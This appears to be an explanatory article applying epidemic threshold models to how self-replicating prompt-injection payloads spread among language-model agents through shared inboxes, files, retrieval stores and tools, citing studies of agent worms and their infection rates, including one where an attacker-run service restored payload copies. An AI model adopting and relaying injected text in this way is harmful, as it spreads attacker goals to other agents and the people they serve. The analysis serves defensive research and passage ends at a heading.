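# How language-model agents are connected through shared inboxes, retrieval stores and tool servers

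## Contact networks, hubs and the epidemic threshold

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text and acts through tools, for example by sending email or editing files, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. Two agents can influence each other without exchanging messages if they read and write the same mailboxes, documents or databases. A piece of text may cause the agents that read it to copy it. The copying may die out after a few steps or reach a large share of all agents. The outcome depends partly on how readily an agent obeys the text, and partly on which agents read what other agents write.

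In an office, an agent working for the sales manager might read a market report in a shared folder and later write a briefing. Another agent, working for the finance director, reads the briefing and drafts an email from it. A sentence from the report may end up in the email, even though neither agent addressed the other. If that sentence is a *payload*, meaning text that can make an agent that reads it pass it on, the payload has travelled through two agents. The report and the briefing are *resources*, meaning anything that several agents can read or write. The path by which the sales agent's words entered the finance agent's context (the text a model has before it when it acts) is a *contact*.

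Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, make much the same distinction between exposure and infection. In their model, a contact occurs when one agent session takes in text that another session emitted, but the reading session may ignore that text and so not be infected. They leave it to future work to measure how often such contacts happen in deployed systems and how quickly an affected agent recovers.

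In *retrieval*, software searches a collection of documents, called the retrieval store, for passages that match a query and places them in an agent's context. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 according to Granados (2026), connects AI applications to outside programs, called MCP servers, that supply tools and data. The official MCP documentation lists "resources" as one of the things a server can offer, beside tools and prompts. In a contact network, the word also covers tools, because a tool's output can carry one agent's text to another just as well as a file can. Agents can exchange messages directly through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which the Linux Foundation (2025) describes as an open protocol, created by Google, for secure communication and collaboration between agents. An A2A agent publishes a card describing itself at a fixed web path, and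 the Agentic AI Foundation says more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

### Degree, tails and two kinds of epidemic

A contact network represents agents as nodes and the contacts between them as links. The *degree* k of a node is the number of its links, and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree. A *hub* is a node whose degree is far above the average. The *second moment*, written ⟨k²⟩, is the average of the squared degree. Squaring gives large values great weight. Ten nodes of degree 5 have the same total degree as one node of degree 50, but they add 250 to the sum of squares, while the single node adds 2,500.

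In a *power law* with exponent γ, the share of nodes with degree k falls off as k to the power −γ. With γ = 2.5, doubling the degree makes such nodes about 5.7 times rarer, whether the step is from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. In an exponential distribution, every ten additional links divide the number of nodes by the same factor, so high-degree nodes become rare much faster. *Heavy-tailed* describes any distribution in which very large values are much more common than an exponential distribution allows. A power law is one of several heavy-tailed distributions, and telling them apart takes statistical tests.

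In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), an infected node can infect its neighbours until it recovers, after which it is immune. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), a node that recovers can be infected again at once, so the infection can persist at a steady level instead of dying out.

An agent whose operator has patched it against a payload behaves roughly as in an SIR model. An agent that starts every session with a clean context but rereads the same contaminated file is closer to an SIS model. Wu and colleagues likewise assume that a reset session becomes susceptible again.

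### Why hubs count twice

The standard solution for SIR is Newman's, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*. It describes each link by one number, the *transmissibility* T, which is the probability that the infection crosses the link at some point while the sender is infected. If an agent reads a contaminated file ten times, and each reading carries an independent 5% risk of infection, T for that link is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

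Now follow a payload that has just arrived somewhere along a randomly chosen link. It has probably not arrived at a typical node. A node with 100 links sits at the end of 100 times as many links as a node with one, so the chance of landing on a node is proportional to its degree. From there the payload has k − 1 further links open to it, all except the one it came by. Averaging over where it might have landed gives the *branching factor*, (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩. Each of those links transmits with probability T, so when T times the branching factor is below one, every generation of copies is on average smaller than the last and the outbreak dies. The *epidemic threshold* is the value of T at which the product equals one:

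T_c = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

A hub's degree enters the sum twice, because a hub is easily reached and can then reach many others. The threshold therefore depends on the second moment of the degree distribution, not only on the average degree.

Newman's derivation treats transmission on different links as independent, but an agent that stays infected for longer is more likely to infect each of its neighbours. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* corrects this error and finds the same threshold.

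SIS needs a different quantity, the ratio λ of the rate at which infection crosses a link to the rate at which a node recovers. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, give its threshold as

λ_c = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

in the mean-field approximation, which treats all nodes of the same degree alike and replaces each node's actual neighbours with average ones. Nothing is subtracted in the denominator because a node can also send the infection back the way it came, to a neighbour that has recovered in the meantime. Since λ is a ratio of rates and T a probability, the two thresholds are not interchangeable.

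Two networks with the same average number of links per agent can have very different epidemic thresholds. If every agent has exactly five links, then ⟨k⟩ = 5, ⟨k²⟩ = 25 and T_c = 5/(25 − 5) = 0.25. If 99% of agents have one link and 1% have 401, the average is still 5, but ⟨k²⟩ is 1,609 and T_c = 5/(1,609 − 5), or about 0.003. A payload that crosses each link with probability 0.01 dies out in the first network but can spread in the second.

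Hubs lower the threshold for an epidemic but do not necessarily make it larger. At T = 0.01, Newman's equation for the size of an epidemic gives about 1.7% of all agents infected in the network with hubs, including nearly every hub but fewer than 1% of the other agents. At T = 0.5, the epidemic is instead larger in the uniform network, infecting about 95% of agents compared with 41% in the network with hubs, where most agents have only one link through which they can be infected.

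The example also requires a large population. About four in five of a hub's links, some 320, lead to other hubs, so there must be many more than 320 hubs and hence many more than 32,000 agents. Newman checked his formula on less extreme networks, with 100,000 nodes and a power law of exponent 2 cut off at a degree of around 10. The formula gave a threshold of T_c = 0.329, and his simulations gave 0.32. A model in which everyone mixes with everyone, with the same average number of transmissions, gave 0.558.

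### The vanishing threshold

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani claimed that on power-law networks with exponents γ above 2 and up to 3, the epidemic threshold tends to zero as the network grows. The threshold is the average degree divided by ⟨k²⟩, the mean squared degree. Nodes of degree k contribute to ⟨k²⟩ in proportion to k to the power 2 − γ. For these exponents, the contributions shrink so slowly as k increases that their sum grows without limit as larger hubs appear. The average degree stays finite, so the ratio goes to zero. The pair's companion paper, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, finds the usual nonzero threshold where an exponential bound limits the degrees.

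The research set out to explain why computer virus strains survived for many months (the characteristic lifetime was around 14 months for some types) yet only ever infected a tiny share of machines. Older models could produce this pattern only if every virus happened to be just above the epidemic threshold. That coincidence is unnecessary if there is no threshold. In SIS simulations on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes with exponent 3, infection persisted at low levels, as the theory predicted.

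The share of nodes infected matters as much as the threshold. For the simulated networks, which have an average degree of 6, the paper's approximate formula gives about 7% of nodes infected at λ = 0.1, 0.25% at λ = 0.05, and about one node in nine million at λ = 0.02.

The claim rests on assumptions that agents may well violate. One is random mixing, which means that nodes link by chance, given their degrees. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* relaxes this assumption and finds that the threshold still vanishes when, for instance, hubs tend to link to other hubs. But *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology*, a survey, describes a class of highly clustered power-law networks for which researchers have argued that a threshold remains even at infinite size. In a clustered network, a node's neighbours tend to be one another's neighbours too, much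 like a team of agents that share a folder.

The links in these models are also undirected, so infection can cross them either way. A web page with one author and a million readers can infect all of its readers but can be infected only by its author, so read links and write links need separate counts. Hubs must also transmit about as well per link as other nodes. Newman shows that if transmissibility falls in inverse proportion to the sender's degree, no epidemic is possible under any degree distribution. A busy agent's many contacts might each take in little of what it writes, but this should not be assumed without data.

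In any finite network ⟨k²⟩ is finite, so the threshold is always above zero, by an amount that depends on the network's size. *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, gives formulas for the threshold in the SIS model. With an exponent of 2.5, the formulas give a threshold of about 30% of the value for a uniform network of the same average degree when there are 1,000 nodes, 14% at 10,000 and 3% at a million. With an exponent of exactly 3, the figures are about 58%, 43% and 29%. For a company with a few thousand agents, the difference between the two series matters far more than the fact that both tend to zero as the network grows. A cap on degree, such as a limit on how many agents may read one mailbox, has a similar effect to small network size because it bounds the second moment.

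The exponent of 3 is a less firm boundary for SIS than the mean-field formula suggests. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras show that on a network with fixed links, the SIS threshold vanishes whenever the largest hub keeps growing, even if ⟨k²⟩ stays finite. A hub infects its neighbours, recovers, and catches the infection back from them. With 400 neighbours, this loop sustains itself once λ exceeds 1/√400, or 0.05, whatever the rest of the network looks like. In SIR the loop cannot start because the hub is immune after its first infection. Their SIR simulations at exponent 4.5 agree with the ordinary SIR formula. Ferreira, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2012), in *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks*, confirmed with larger simulations that a theory using the actual links is generally more accurate for SIS than the mean-field one, though it often misses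 the exact value. *Cumulative Merging Percolation and the epidemic transition of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model* (2019) finds that above exponent 3 the threshold falls more slowly than that theory predicts. If contacts reshuffle quickly, the mean-field formula becomes accurate again, so choosing a formula for agents requires knowing how quickly their contacts change.

Research on agents has so far made little use of these ideas. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-propagating attacks, assumes that every agent has five contacts. It multiplies this number by the attack's success rate, which ranges from 0.40 to 0.84 across models, and obtains between 2 and 4.2 new infections per infected agent. If treated as transmissibilities, these success rates exceed both thresholds in the worked case, 0.25 for the uniform network and 0.003 for the network with hubs, so the attack would spread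 in either network. If better defences cut the success rate to 0.02, the attack would spread only in the network with hubs.

There is better evidence that position matters for the spread of conventions. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 10,000 agents using behaviour extracted from four language models, and planted agents that kept promoting a rival word. On a power-law network with exponent 2.5, the median share of planted agents needed to overturn the established word was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% at random positions and 35% among the least connected. These percentages do not carry over to payloads, because a convention spreads when enough neighbours repeat it, while a payload may need to be read only once.

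Researchers therefore need to measure whether a few very well-connected nodes bring the epidemic threshold close to zero for deployed agents. They must first define what counts as a contact, then build the network of agents and resources, and then test how heavy the tail of its degree distribution is. Email, retrieval, web pages and tool servers each have their own pattern of readers and writers, so researchers need to measure each channel separately before combining them into a single threshold.

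## Deciding what counts as a contact between two agents

Suppose 100 other agents have permission to open the folder that holds the sales agent's briefing. Five of them open it, and two of those five repeat a planted sentence from the briefing in something they write. The sales agent has 100 contacts if we count every agent with access, five if we count those that opened the folder, and two if we count only those that repeated the sentence. It might look like a hub by the first count but almost certainly not by the last.

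A payload spreads from one agent to another and onwards in five steps. An agent writes it into a resource. The resource keeps it until somebody reads it. A query or task brings it into a second agent's context. The second agent adopts it, either by following it or by storing it for later. Finally, the second agent writes it into another resource. The process can stop between any two steps. A spam filter may delete the email carrying the payload, a colleague may overwrite the paragraph containing it, a search may return other documents, or the second agent may ignore it or never write anything that others see.

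Once the first agent has written the payload, the probability of a full passage is the product of the probabilities of the other four steps, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If each of these probabilities is 80%, the full passage succeeds about 41% of the time. The second agent's writing is also the first step of the next passage, so a model must include it only once.

An agent can pass on a payload days after reading it. Many assistants keep a private memory file that they reread at the start of each session, and this file can carry a payload from a report read in March to an email written in April. The file is not a resource in the sense used here, because only one agent reads it.

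### Access, exposure and transmission

An agent has *access* to another agent's text if it can read that text. *Exposure* means that it did read the text while it contained the payload. *Transmission* means that it also adopted the payload and passed it on. Each definition of contact gives a different network of the same agents. Permission lists show access and read logs show exposure, but transmission can be observed only in an experiment or a real outbreak.

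The transmissibility T has to match the network whose links are counted. Suppose every agent is in the sales agent's position, with 100 possible readers, of whom five read the file, and each reader adopts and passes on the payload with probability 0.4. On the access network, a link transmits only if the reader opens the file and then adopts the payload, so T is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, and 100 links give two new infections. On the exposure network, five links with T = 0.4 also give two. On the transmission network, every link has already succeeded, so the two links are the two infections. An analyst who takes the links from permission lists but the success rate from a laboratory test in which every agent reads the payload would calculate 100 × 0.4 = 40 new infections per infected agent, which is 20 times too many.

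A network based on access permissions can also hide hubs. If 100 agents can read each agent's output, but five agents in every hundred are read by all 100 and the other 95 by none, the average number of readers is five, the same as if every agent had five readers. The permission lists are also the same in both cases, so only a network of exposures, built from actual reads, shows that the reads are concentrated on a few agents. An access network may instead show hubs where no reads occur. A company-wide folder that every agent may open looks like an enormous hub even if no agent has opened it in a year.

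Exposure is therefore the most useful basis for a threshold calculation, and it is close to what Wu and colleagues call a contact. Access is still useful as an outer limit, since it shows which exposures could happen later. Transmission is less useful because it depends on the particular payload and model. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks on other models, succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in one test, compared with 13% for human testers. A transmission network measured with the human testers' attempts would have missed most of the links that GPT-Red could use, even though the agents would have been reading the same material.

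OpenAI's September 2026 report on self-replicating prompt injections shows why the steps need separate records. A *prompt injection* is text from an outside source that an agent treats as an instruction. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), agents in OpenAI's examples copied the injected text into their own emails and files, and OpenAI observed no impact outside simulated tool calls. An agent that copies the injected text into a simulated email has adopted the text and written it out. The text reaches another agent only if that agent also receives the email, reads it and adopts the text.

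CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the injections in June 2026, while using GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6. The copying did not arise entirely by itself, because the training OpenAI describes had the added goal that an injection must make the model repeat it in an output others can see. OpenAI describes one of its cases as "multi-hop", but the hops are successive reads by a single agent. In studies of spread, a hop usually means a step from one infected agent to the next, so the two hop counts are not comparable.

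### How channels differ

The exposures a channel can create depend on who can write to it, who reads from it, whether the reading is automatic, and how long the text stays. OpenAI, writing about its Atlas browser agent, lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as places where an agent may encounter untrusted instructions. The table sorts the main channels by these four properties. Its entries describe common arrangements, most of which an operator can change.

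| Channel | Who can write | Who reads | Is reading automatic? | How long the text stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Anyone who has the address, unless a filter intervenes | The agent that handles the mailbox | Sometimes: some assistants process every message on arrival, others search on request | Until someone deletes it |
| Shared document | People and agents with editing rights | Agents with reading rights whose tasks call for it | Usually not | Until someone edits it out, and longer in copies |
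| Retrieval store | Anyone whose text the index takes in | Agents whose queries match the text | The search often is, but it returns only the best matches | Until someone removes the entry or rebuilds the index |
| Web page | The owner and, on a forum, any user | Any agent that fetches the page | No: a task, link or search must lead there | Until the owner changes it, and longer in caches |
| Tool output | The tool's operator and anyone whose data the tool returns | Agents that call the tool | Usually, once the agent has called the tool | For one call, or as long as the underlying record exists |
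| Direct message | Agents with permission to contact the recipient | The recipient or group | Usually | For the session, or longer if the recipient stores it |

An inbox, unlike a popular web page, has many possible writers and typically one reader. An agent whose inbox receives text from 10,000 senders is easy to infect, but receiving that text doesn't give the agent more readers. To spread a payload widely, an agent has to be easy to reach and have many readers of its own.

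Tools are harder to classify than the other channels because the program that returns the text may not have written it. A tool that reports the temperature returns text its operator controls, but a tool that fetches customer complaints returns whatever the customers or their agents wrote. Those customers and agents should be counted as the writers, since counting only the operator would record one writer instead of thousands.

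If an assistant automatically processes each email on arrival, it is exposed to every message that gets past the filter without anyone deciding to open it, so the mail server's delivery log is nearly a list of contacts. If the assistant opens a message only when its user asks about it, the log shows only which messages the assistant had access to.

Email assistants that use retrieval fall between these two cases. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi studied them in *Here comes the AI worm* (released in 2024, published at the CCS security conference in 2025), using 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the assistant stores each incoming message automatically, but a stored message affects what the assistant writes only if a later search retrieves it into the model's context. Nassi, quoted in Schneier (2024),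 describes the search as a response to a user's query.

Retrieval determines which stored emails become contacts. Two messages may arrive in the same store on the same day, but if the user asks only about travel plans, the assistant may retrieve one every week and never the other. The sender of the retrieved message has a contact with the assistant, while the other sender has only access. An exposure network for such assistants therefore has to be built from records of what the search returned. Some documents may be returned far more often than others.

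The longer a text is stored, the more agents can read it. A direct message that disappears with the session can infect only the agents in that conversation, but a stored document can infect an agent that starts work months after the writer has been cleaned or switched off. An epidemic model that ends an agent's infectious period when the agent recovers would therefore miss later contacts through the files it wrote.

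### Measured spread through shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures several of the five steps separately for one channel, shared files. It simulates groups of people who each have one personal assistant. The assistants cannot message one another or read one another's memory. Text passes between them only when one assistant writes a file and another person asks their own assistant to read or edit it.

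The researchers model the work as a time-ordered network of agents and files. A read link runs from a particular version of a file to the agent that reads it, and a write link runs from an agent to the version it produces. If Bob's assistant reads Alice's notes on Monday and Alice's assistant adds a payload to them on Tuesday, Monday's read did not expose Bob's assistant. A network that pools a month of reads without dates would still show a possible infection there. It could also join a link from Alice to Bob on the 20th to a link from Bob to Carol on the 5th, creating a path from Alice to Carol that no payload could follow.

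The main test used 36 simulated workflows with 3 to 12 agents and 10 to 20 time steps. They covered six settings, including customer support, healthcare operations and social gatherings. On average, an agent received 1.2 files from other agents in the least busy workflows and 4.6 in the busiest. Each run started with one file that contained a payload, and the researchers ran every workflow twice with each of four models. They also ran three larger workflows, with 30 agents each, once with each of the same four models. These 12 runs lasted up to 60 time steps and started with three contaminated files.

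Spread between agents begins at the second hop, when a file that an infected agent wrote infects another agent. The first hop doesn't count because the agent gets the payload from the attacker's starting file. In the main test, 57% of runs reached the second hop with GPT-5.6 Luna, 67% with Kimi-K2.6, 92% with GPT-OSS-120B and 93% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The researchers then examined *clean reads*, which are reads of a file by an agent not yet infected. Depending on the model, the file carried the payload in 18% to 55% of these reads. When it did, the reader adopted the payload's goal, such as favouring a particular product, in 69% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% with Kimi-K2.6, 94% with GPT-OSS-120B and 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Multiplying the two lowest rates, and then the two highest, puts the chance of infection in a single clean read between 12% and 55%.

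The network of who read whose files was the same for all four models, because they worked through the same schedule of reads. The models differed in how many of those files carried the payload. Infected assistants reproduced the goal in 69% of the files they wrote, but GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often, which led to fewer contaminated reads. The 18% to 55% therefore measures how far the payload had already spread, and it should not be used as a contact rate for another group of agents.

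An estimate of transmissibility based on adoption rates would be too high, because an agent may adopt the goal without being able to pass it on. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of agents adopted the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the copying instruction to spread it further.

#### Who infected whom

In the large runs, the payload reached 60% to 80% of the agents when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% when they ran on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Early in an outbreak, each infected agent infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. Of the infected agents, 53% infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Here a transmission means that an agent reading the payload adopted the goal, whether or not that agent later passed the goal on.

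Chance alone would produce part of this unevenness. An outbreak that starts from three agents and reaches most of a group of 30 has about 0.9 transmissions per infected agent. If all infected agents were equally infectious and the transmissions fell among them at random, about 41% of them would still infect no one, and the top 20% would cause about 53% of transmissions. Timing adds to the unevenness, because an agent that receives the payload late has few uninfected readers left. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run, which is better evidence that position matters than the unevenness itself.

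A single file could spread infection as much as a prolific agent. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file that an agent wrote at step 5 kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. It infected 14 agents directly and eight more through them, accounting for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Elsewhere, a line of infections stalled for more than 20 steps and then resumed because its files were still in circulation. Clearing an assistant's memory does not end such an outbreak, since the next contaminated file the assistant reads can infect it again. The SIS model therefore fits this case better than SIR.

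Long delays also make it hard to tell when a chain of infections has ended. The researchers treated a chain's length as unknown if every agent was infected at the end of the run, or if the run ended within three steps of the chain reaching its greatest depth. This applied to 65 of 69 DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs. Measuring exposure in a real office presents the same problem, because a one-week log would miss readers who open a file in the second week.

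The payload spread about equally far across settings and workloads, but much farther in some workflows than in others. This fits the view that the arrangement and timing of reads matter more than the number of files exchanged, although the study did not vary these factors separately.

The study cannot show whether real offices have hubs, because the researchers designed the workflows and so decided in advance which agents would read whose files. Even in the large runs, an agent could have at most 29 readers, too few to show a heavy tail. Every agent in a run also used the same model. In an office with a mix of models, a resistant model could break many chains if it ran the most widely read agents, but very few if it ran the others.

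The adoption and copying rates were also measured under conditions that favoured the payload. The researchers tuned it separately for each model until it spread in practice workflows. They stopped a search against a fifth model, Grok 4.6, because of the cost, so the results don't include it. The main variant also relied on an outside service, run by the attacker, to restore a clean copy of the payload in the files infected agents wrote. Without the service, the payload degrades with every hop because agents shorten and reword it. An office that blocks connections to such services would probably see less copying, even though its agents would still read the same files.

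## Building the agent–resource network and computing its threshold

An *agent–resource network* has two kinds of node, agents and resources. A *write link* runs from an agent to a resource it writes to, and a *read link* runs from a resource to an agent that reads it. No link joins two agents or two resources, so a payload has to alternate between agents and resources as it spreads. Epidemiologists have long studied infections that alternate in this way, for example between ticks and mice, and their formulas also apply to an agent–resource network extracted from a log.

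### From an access log to a network

Suppose a company's log has six entries.

| Time | Agent | Action | Resource | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | Sales | writes | Briefing | 1 |
| Monday 10:00 | Finance | reads | Briefing | 1 |
| Monday 11:00 | Legal | edits | Briefing | 2 |
| Tuesday 9:00 | Finance | writes | Budget note | 1 |
| Tuesday 10:00 | Support | reads | Briefing | 2 |
| Tuesday 14:00 | Sales | reads | Budget note | 1 |

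An edit counts as a read of the old version followed by a write of the new one, so the log yields three write links and four read links. The briefing has two writers (Sales and Legal) and three readers (Finance, Legal and Support), and the budget note has one writer and one reader.

Choosing the nodes from a real log takes some judgement. An agent node should stand for whatever carries a payload from one task to the next, so fifty sessions that share one memory file are a single agent. A resource node should be the smallest unit that an agent reads at once. If an analyst treats a folder of 500 files as one resource, the network will connect agents that have never opened the same file. Including inactive agents and unused files doesn't affect the result, because the formulas below divide one total by another and a node without links adds nothing to either.

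An agent that reads a file ten times has only one read link to it, because the link's transmissibility already accounts for repeated readings.

The time window for counting links should match how long a payload survives. If an operator wipes an agent's memory every week, counting a month of its writes overstates how many resources it could contaminate after one infection. Reads of a document that stays in use for a year need a much longer window, so read links and write links may need different windows.

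*Share-Borne AI Virus* treats every version of a file as a separate node. Unless the versions are linked, this approach would miss text that survives an edit. Support reads version 2 of the briefing, but most of what Sales wrote in version 1 is probably still there. For a threshold calculation, it is simpler to keep one node per resource and use the version history to check which reads came after a given write and whether the text was still there.

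### The threshold with undirected links

We assume for now that every agent that reads a resource also writes to it, as team members do with a shared plan. The links are then undirected, although a payload may be more likely to cross them in one direction than the other. T_w is the probability that an infected agent writes the payload to a given resource it uses, and T_r is the probability that a contaminated resource infects a given agent that uses it.

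Now follow a payload that has just reached a resource along a random link. The average number of onward links is the branching factor from the single-network threshold, ⟨k(k − 1)⟩/⟨k⟩, here taken over resources. Each onward link infects an agent with probability T_r. The newly infected agents have onward links of their own, ⟨k(k − 1)⟩/⟨k⟩ on average, this time taken over agents, and each of those contaminates a resource with probability T_w. One full round, from resource to agent to resource, multiplies the number of contaminated resources by

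R = T_w · T_r · [⟨k(k − 1)⟩/⟨k⟩]_resources · [⟨k(k − 1)⟩/⟨k⟩]_agents

In the SIR model, the payload can cause a large outbreak only if R exceeds 1. Newman derived this condition in 2002 for a disease that passes only between men and women. If every agent uses five resources and every resource has 40 users, the two branching factors are 4 and 39, so the critical value of T_w · T_r is 1/156, or about 0.0064. R depends on the two transmissibilities only through their product, so halving the rate at which agents write the payload lowers R as much as halving the rate at which they adopt it.

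Gómez-Gardeñes, Latora and colleagues (2007), in *Spreading of sexually transmitted diseases in heterosexual populations*, derived the threshold condition for SIS. As in a single network, ⟨k²⟩ replaces ⟨k(k − 1)⟩, here for both agents and resources, and the rate ratio λ replaces each transmissibility. The SIR and SIS conditions differ most when agents have few links. If every agent uses only one resource, the agents' branching factor in SIR is zero and the payload never reaches a second resource. In SIS the corresponding factor is 1, and a popular resource and its users can keep reinfecting each other.

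#### Why one heavy tail can be enough

The agents' and resources' factors multiply, so a very large one can make up for a modest one. If every agent uses five resources and the number of users per resource follows a power law with exponent 2.5, the agents' factor stays at 4 as the network grows. The resources' factor roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the number of resources, provided the number of agents grows too, so the critical product tends to zero.

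Bisanzio, Bertolotti and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling the Spread of Vector-Borne Diseases on Bipartite Networks*, tested this in SIS simulations of ticks and the animals they feed on. The number of ticks per animal followed a power law, and the number of animals per tick followed a Poisson distribution, which has no heavy tail. The threshold fell steadily as the network grew. When both distributions were Poisson, the threshold did not change with network size.

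However, the decline is slower than in a network with only one kind of node. If a and b are the values of ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ on the two sides, the formulas of Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues give a critical rate of 1/√(ab) for the two-sided network, where the rate is the geometric mean of the two values of λ. Ignoring the division into two groups gives 2/(a + b), which is never higher. For a population of one million, with the numbers of sexual partners reported in national surveys, the two-sided threshold was 53% higher than the undivided one for Sweden and 130% higher for the United Kingdom. The two ratios may well differ more between agents and resources than between men and women. With a = 1,000 for resources and b = 4 for agents, the two-sided threshold is about eight times as high as the undivided one.

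### Separating reading from writing

Unlike the team's shared plan, most resources have different numbers of readers and writers. A company handbook, for example, may have thousands of readers but only three editors. Let w be the number of write links a node has and r the number of read links.

A payload can reach a resource only along a write link, so the chance of reaching a particular resource is proportional to its number of writers. It leaves along the read links. The average number of onward links is therefore ⟨wr⟩/⟨w⟩ over resources. The quantity ⟨wr⟩ is a *mixed moment*, the average of each resource's writer count multiplied by its reader count. A payload reaches an agent along a read link and leaves along write links, which gives ⟨rw⟩/⟨r⟩ over agents. Together,

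R = T_w · T_r · (⟨wr⟩/⟨w⟩ over resources) · (⟨rw⟩/⟨r⟩ over agents)

Nothing is subtracted this time, because the link by which the payload arrived was never one of the links by which it could leave.

Both factors can be computed from a log. The first is the number of readers a write reaches, averaged over all write links. The second is the number of resources a reader writes to, averaged over all read links. In the six-entry log, the two writes to the briefing reach three readers each and the write to the budget note reaches one, for an average of 7/3. Three of the four read links lead to an agent that writes to one resource, and the fourth leads to Support, which writes to none, for an average of 3/4. The product is 1.75, so a payload that crossed every link would seem able to keep spreading.

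According to the dates, only Support reads the briefing after Legal has edited it, so the three writes reach three, one and one later readers, an average of 5/3 per write. Sales writes nothing after reading the budget note, so only two of the four reads are followed by a write, an average of 1/2 per read. The product falls to 0.83. Six entries are too few to estimate anything, and the log ends before some later reads and writes could occur. But counting links without their order overstates R in the same way in a log of any length.

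#### Agreement with published results

Most work on directed networks deals with a single kind of node, where each factor appears on its own. In *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks*, Schwartz, Cohen and colleagues removed nodes at random to find when the network falls apart, which is equivalent for this purpose to letting transmissions fail at random. With j incoming and k outgoing links per node, the share of nodes that must remain is ⟨k⟩/⟨jk⟩. Boguñá and Serrano, in *Generalized percolation in random directed networks*, obtained the same condition when no link runs both ways. Tanimoto (2011), in *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks*, derived it with a mean-field argument and found that it holds for both SIR and SIS.

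*Approximating the largest eigenvalue of network adjacency matrices* (Restrepo, Ott and Hunt, 2007) provides a check on the product of the two factors. The largest eigenvalue of a network's link matrix is the rate at which the number of paths grows with each additional step. The paper's approximation allows for several kinds of node, and for two kinds that alternate, it gives an eigenvalue equal to the square root of the product of the two factors. A round takes two steps, so squaring the eigenvalue and multiplying by T_w · T_r gives R.

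#### Distributing and relaying

If a resource's number of writers is uncorrelated with its number of readers, ⟨wr⟩ equals ⟨w⟩⟨r⟩ and the resources' factor reduces to ⟨r⟩, the average number of readers. The factor no longer depends on the second moment, so a heavy tail of reader counts no longer lowers the threshold. An extreme case is a page that a million agents read but none can write to. The page can distribute a payload that its owner or an intruder puts there, but it cannot relay one from an infected agent.

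In some real networks, the numbers of links into and out of a node are far from independent. On the website of Notre Dame University, Schwartz and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 links into each page and 4.6 out. If the two counts were independent, ⟨jk⟩ would be about 21, but the measured value was about 200, which lowers the threshold from 0.22 to about 0.02. The correlation between agents' reads and writes may be weaker or stronger than the correlation between links on these pages.

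A partial correlation between nodes' incoming and outgoing links can be enough to make the threshold vanish. Schwartz and colleagues consider a network in which a fixed share of nodes have matching ranks, so that those with the most incoming links also have the most outgoing ones. If the two power laws have exponents γ₁ and γ₂, the threshold vanishes whenever (γ₁ − 2)(γ₂ − 2) is at most 1. Exponents of 2.5 for readers and 3.5 for writers meet this condition, even though a power law with exponent 3.5 has a finite second moment. Exponents of 2.5 and 4.5 do not meet it.

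Agents that read and write the same resource create such a correlation. Boguñá and Serrano started from directed networks with independent counts and exponents of at most 3, and made a small share of the links run both ways. In an infinite network, any share above zero removes the threshold. If 1% of the agents that read a page also comment on it, a page with r readers has about r/100 writers. The two counts are then proportional, and the resources' factor becomes ⟨r²⟩/⟨r⟩, just as if every reader commented. Having few commenters lowers only the agents' factor. A comment function that hardly any agents use can therefore let a popular page pass content from some agents to many others, instead of only distributing its own.

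### A thousand agents and one popular resource

In this example, 1,000 agents each read five resources and write to one. Every agent reads one large resource and four of 100 smaller ones, which have 40 readers each. Because every agent writes to exactly one resource, the agents' factor is 1, so R is T_w · T_r times the resources' factor. Only the number of agents that write to the large resource changes in the table.

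| Writers on the large resource | Writers on each smaller one | Resources' factor ⟨wr⟩/⟨w⟩ | Critical T_w · T_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 9.5 (average) | 88 | 0.011 |
| 200 | 8 | 232 | 0.0043 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

When no agents write to the large resource, every write reaches 40 readers and the critical product is 1/40. With 200 writers there, one write in five reaches 1,000 readers, and the critical product is almost six times lower. Moving 42 of the 1,000 write links to the large resource is enough to double R. The reader counts are the same in every row, so an analyst with only these counts could not tell the rows apart. In every row, treating the read links as undirected would give a critical product of 0.0011, and linking every pair of agents that share a resource would connect all 1,000 agents to one another.

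The threshold determines only whether agents can keep a payload spreading, so a single contaminated page on the large resource can still infect many of them when the threshold is high. Suppose T_w and T_r are both 0.1, so their product is 0.01. With no writers on the large resource, R is 0.4 and a payload that starts with one agent soon dies out. But if an outsider plants the payload on the large resource, about 100 agents become infected at once. Their writing then infects at most 67 more before the spread stops.

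### Where the formula fails

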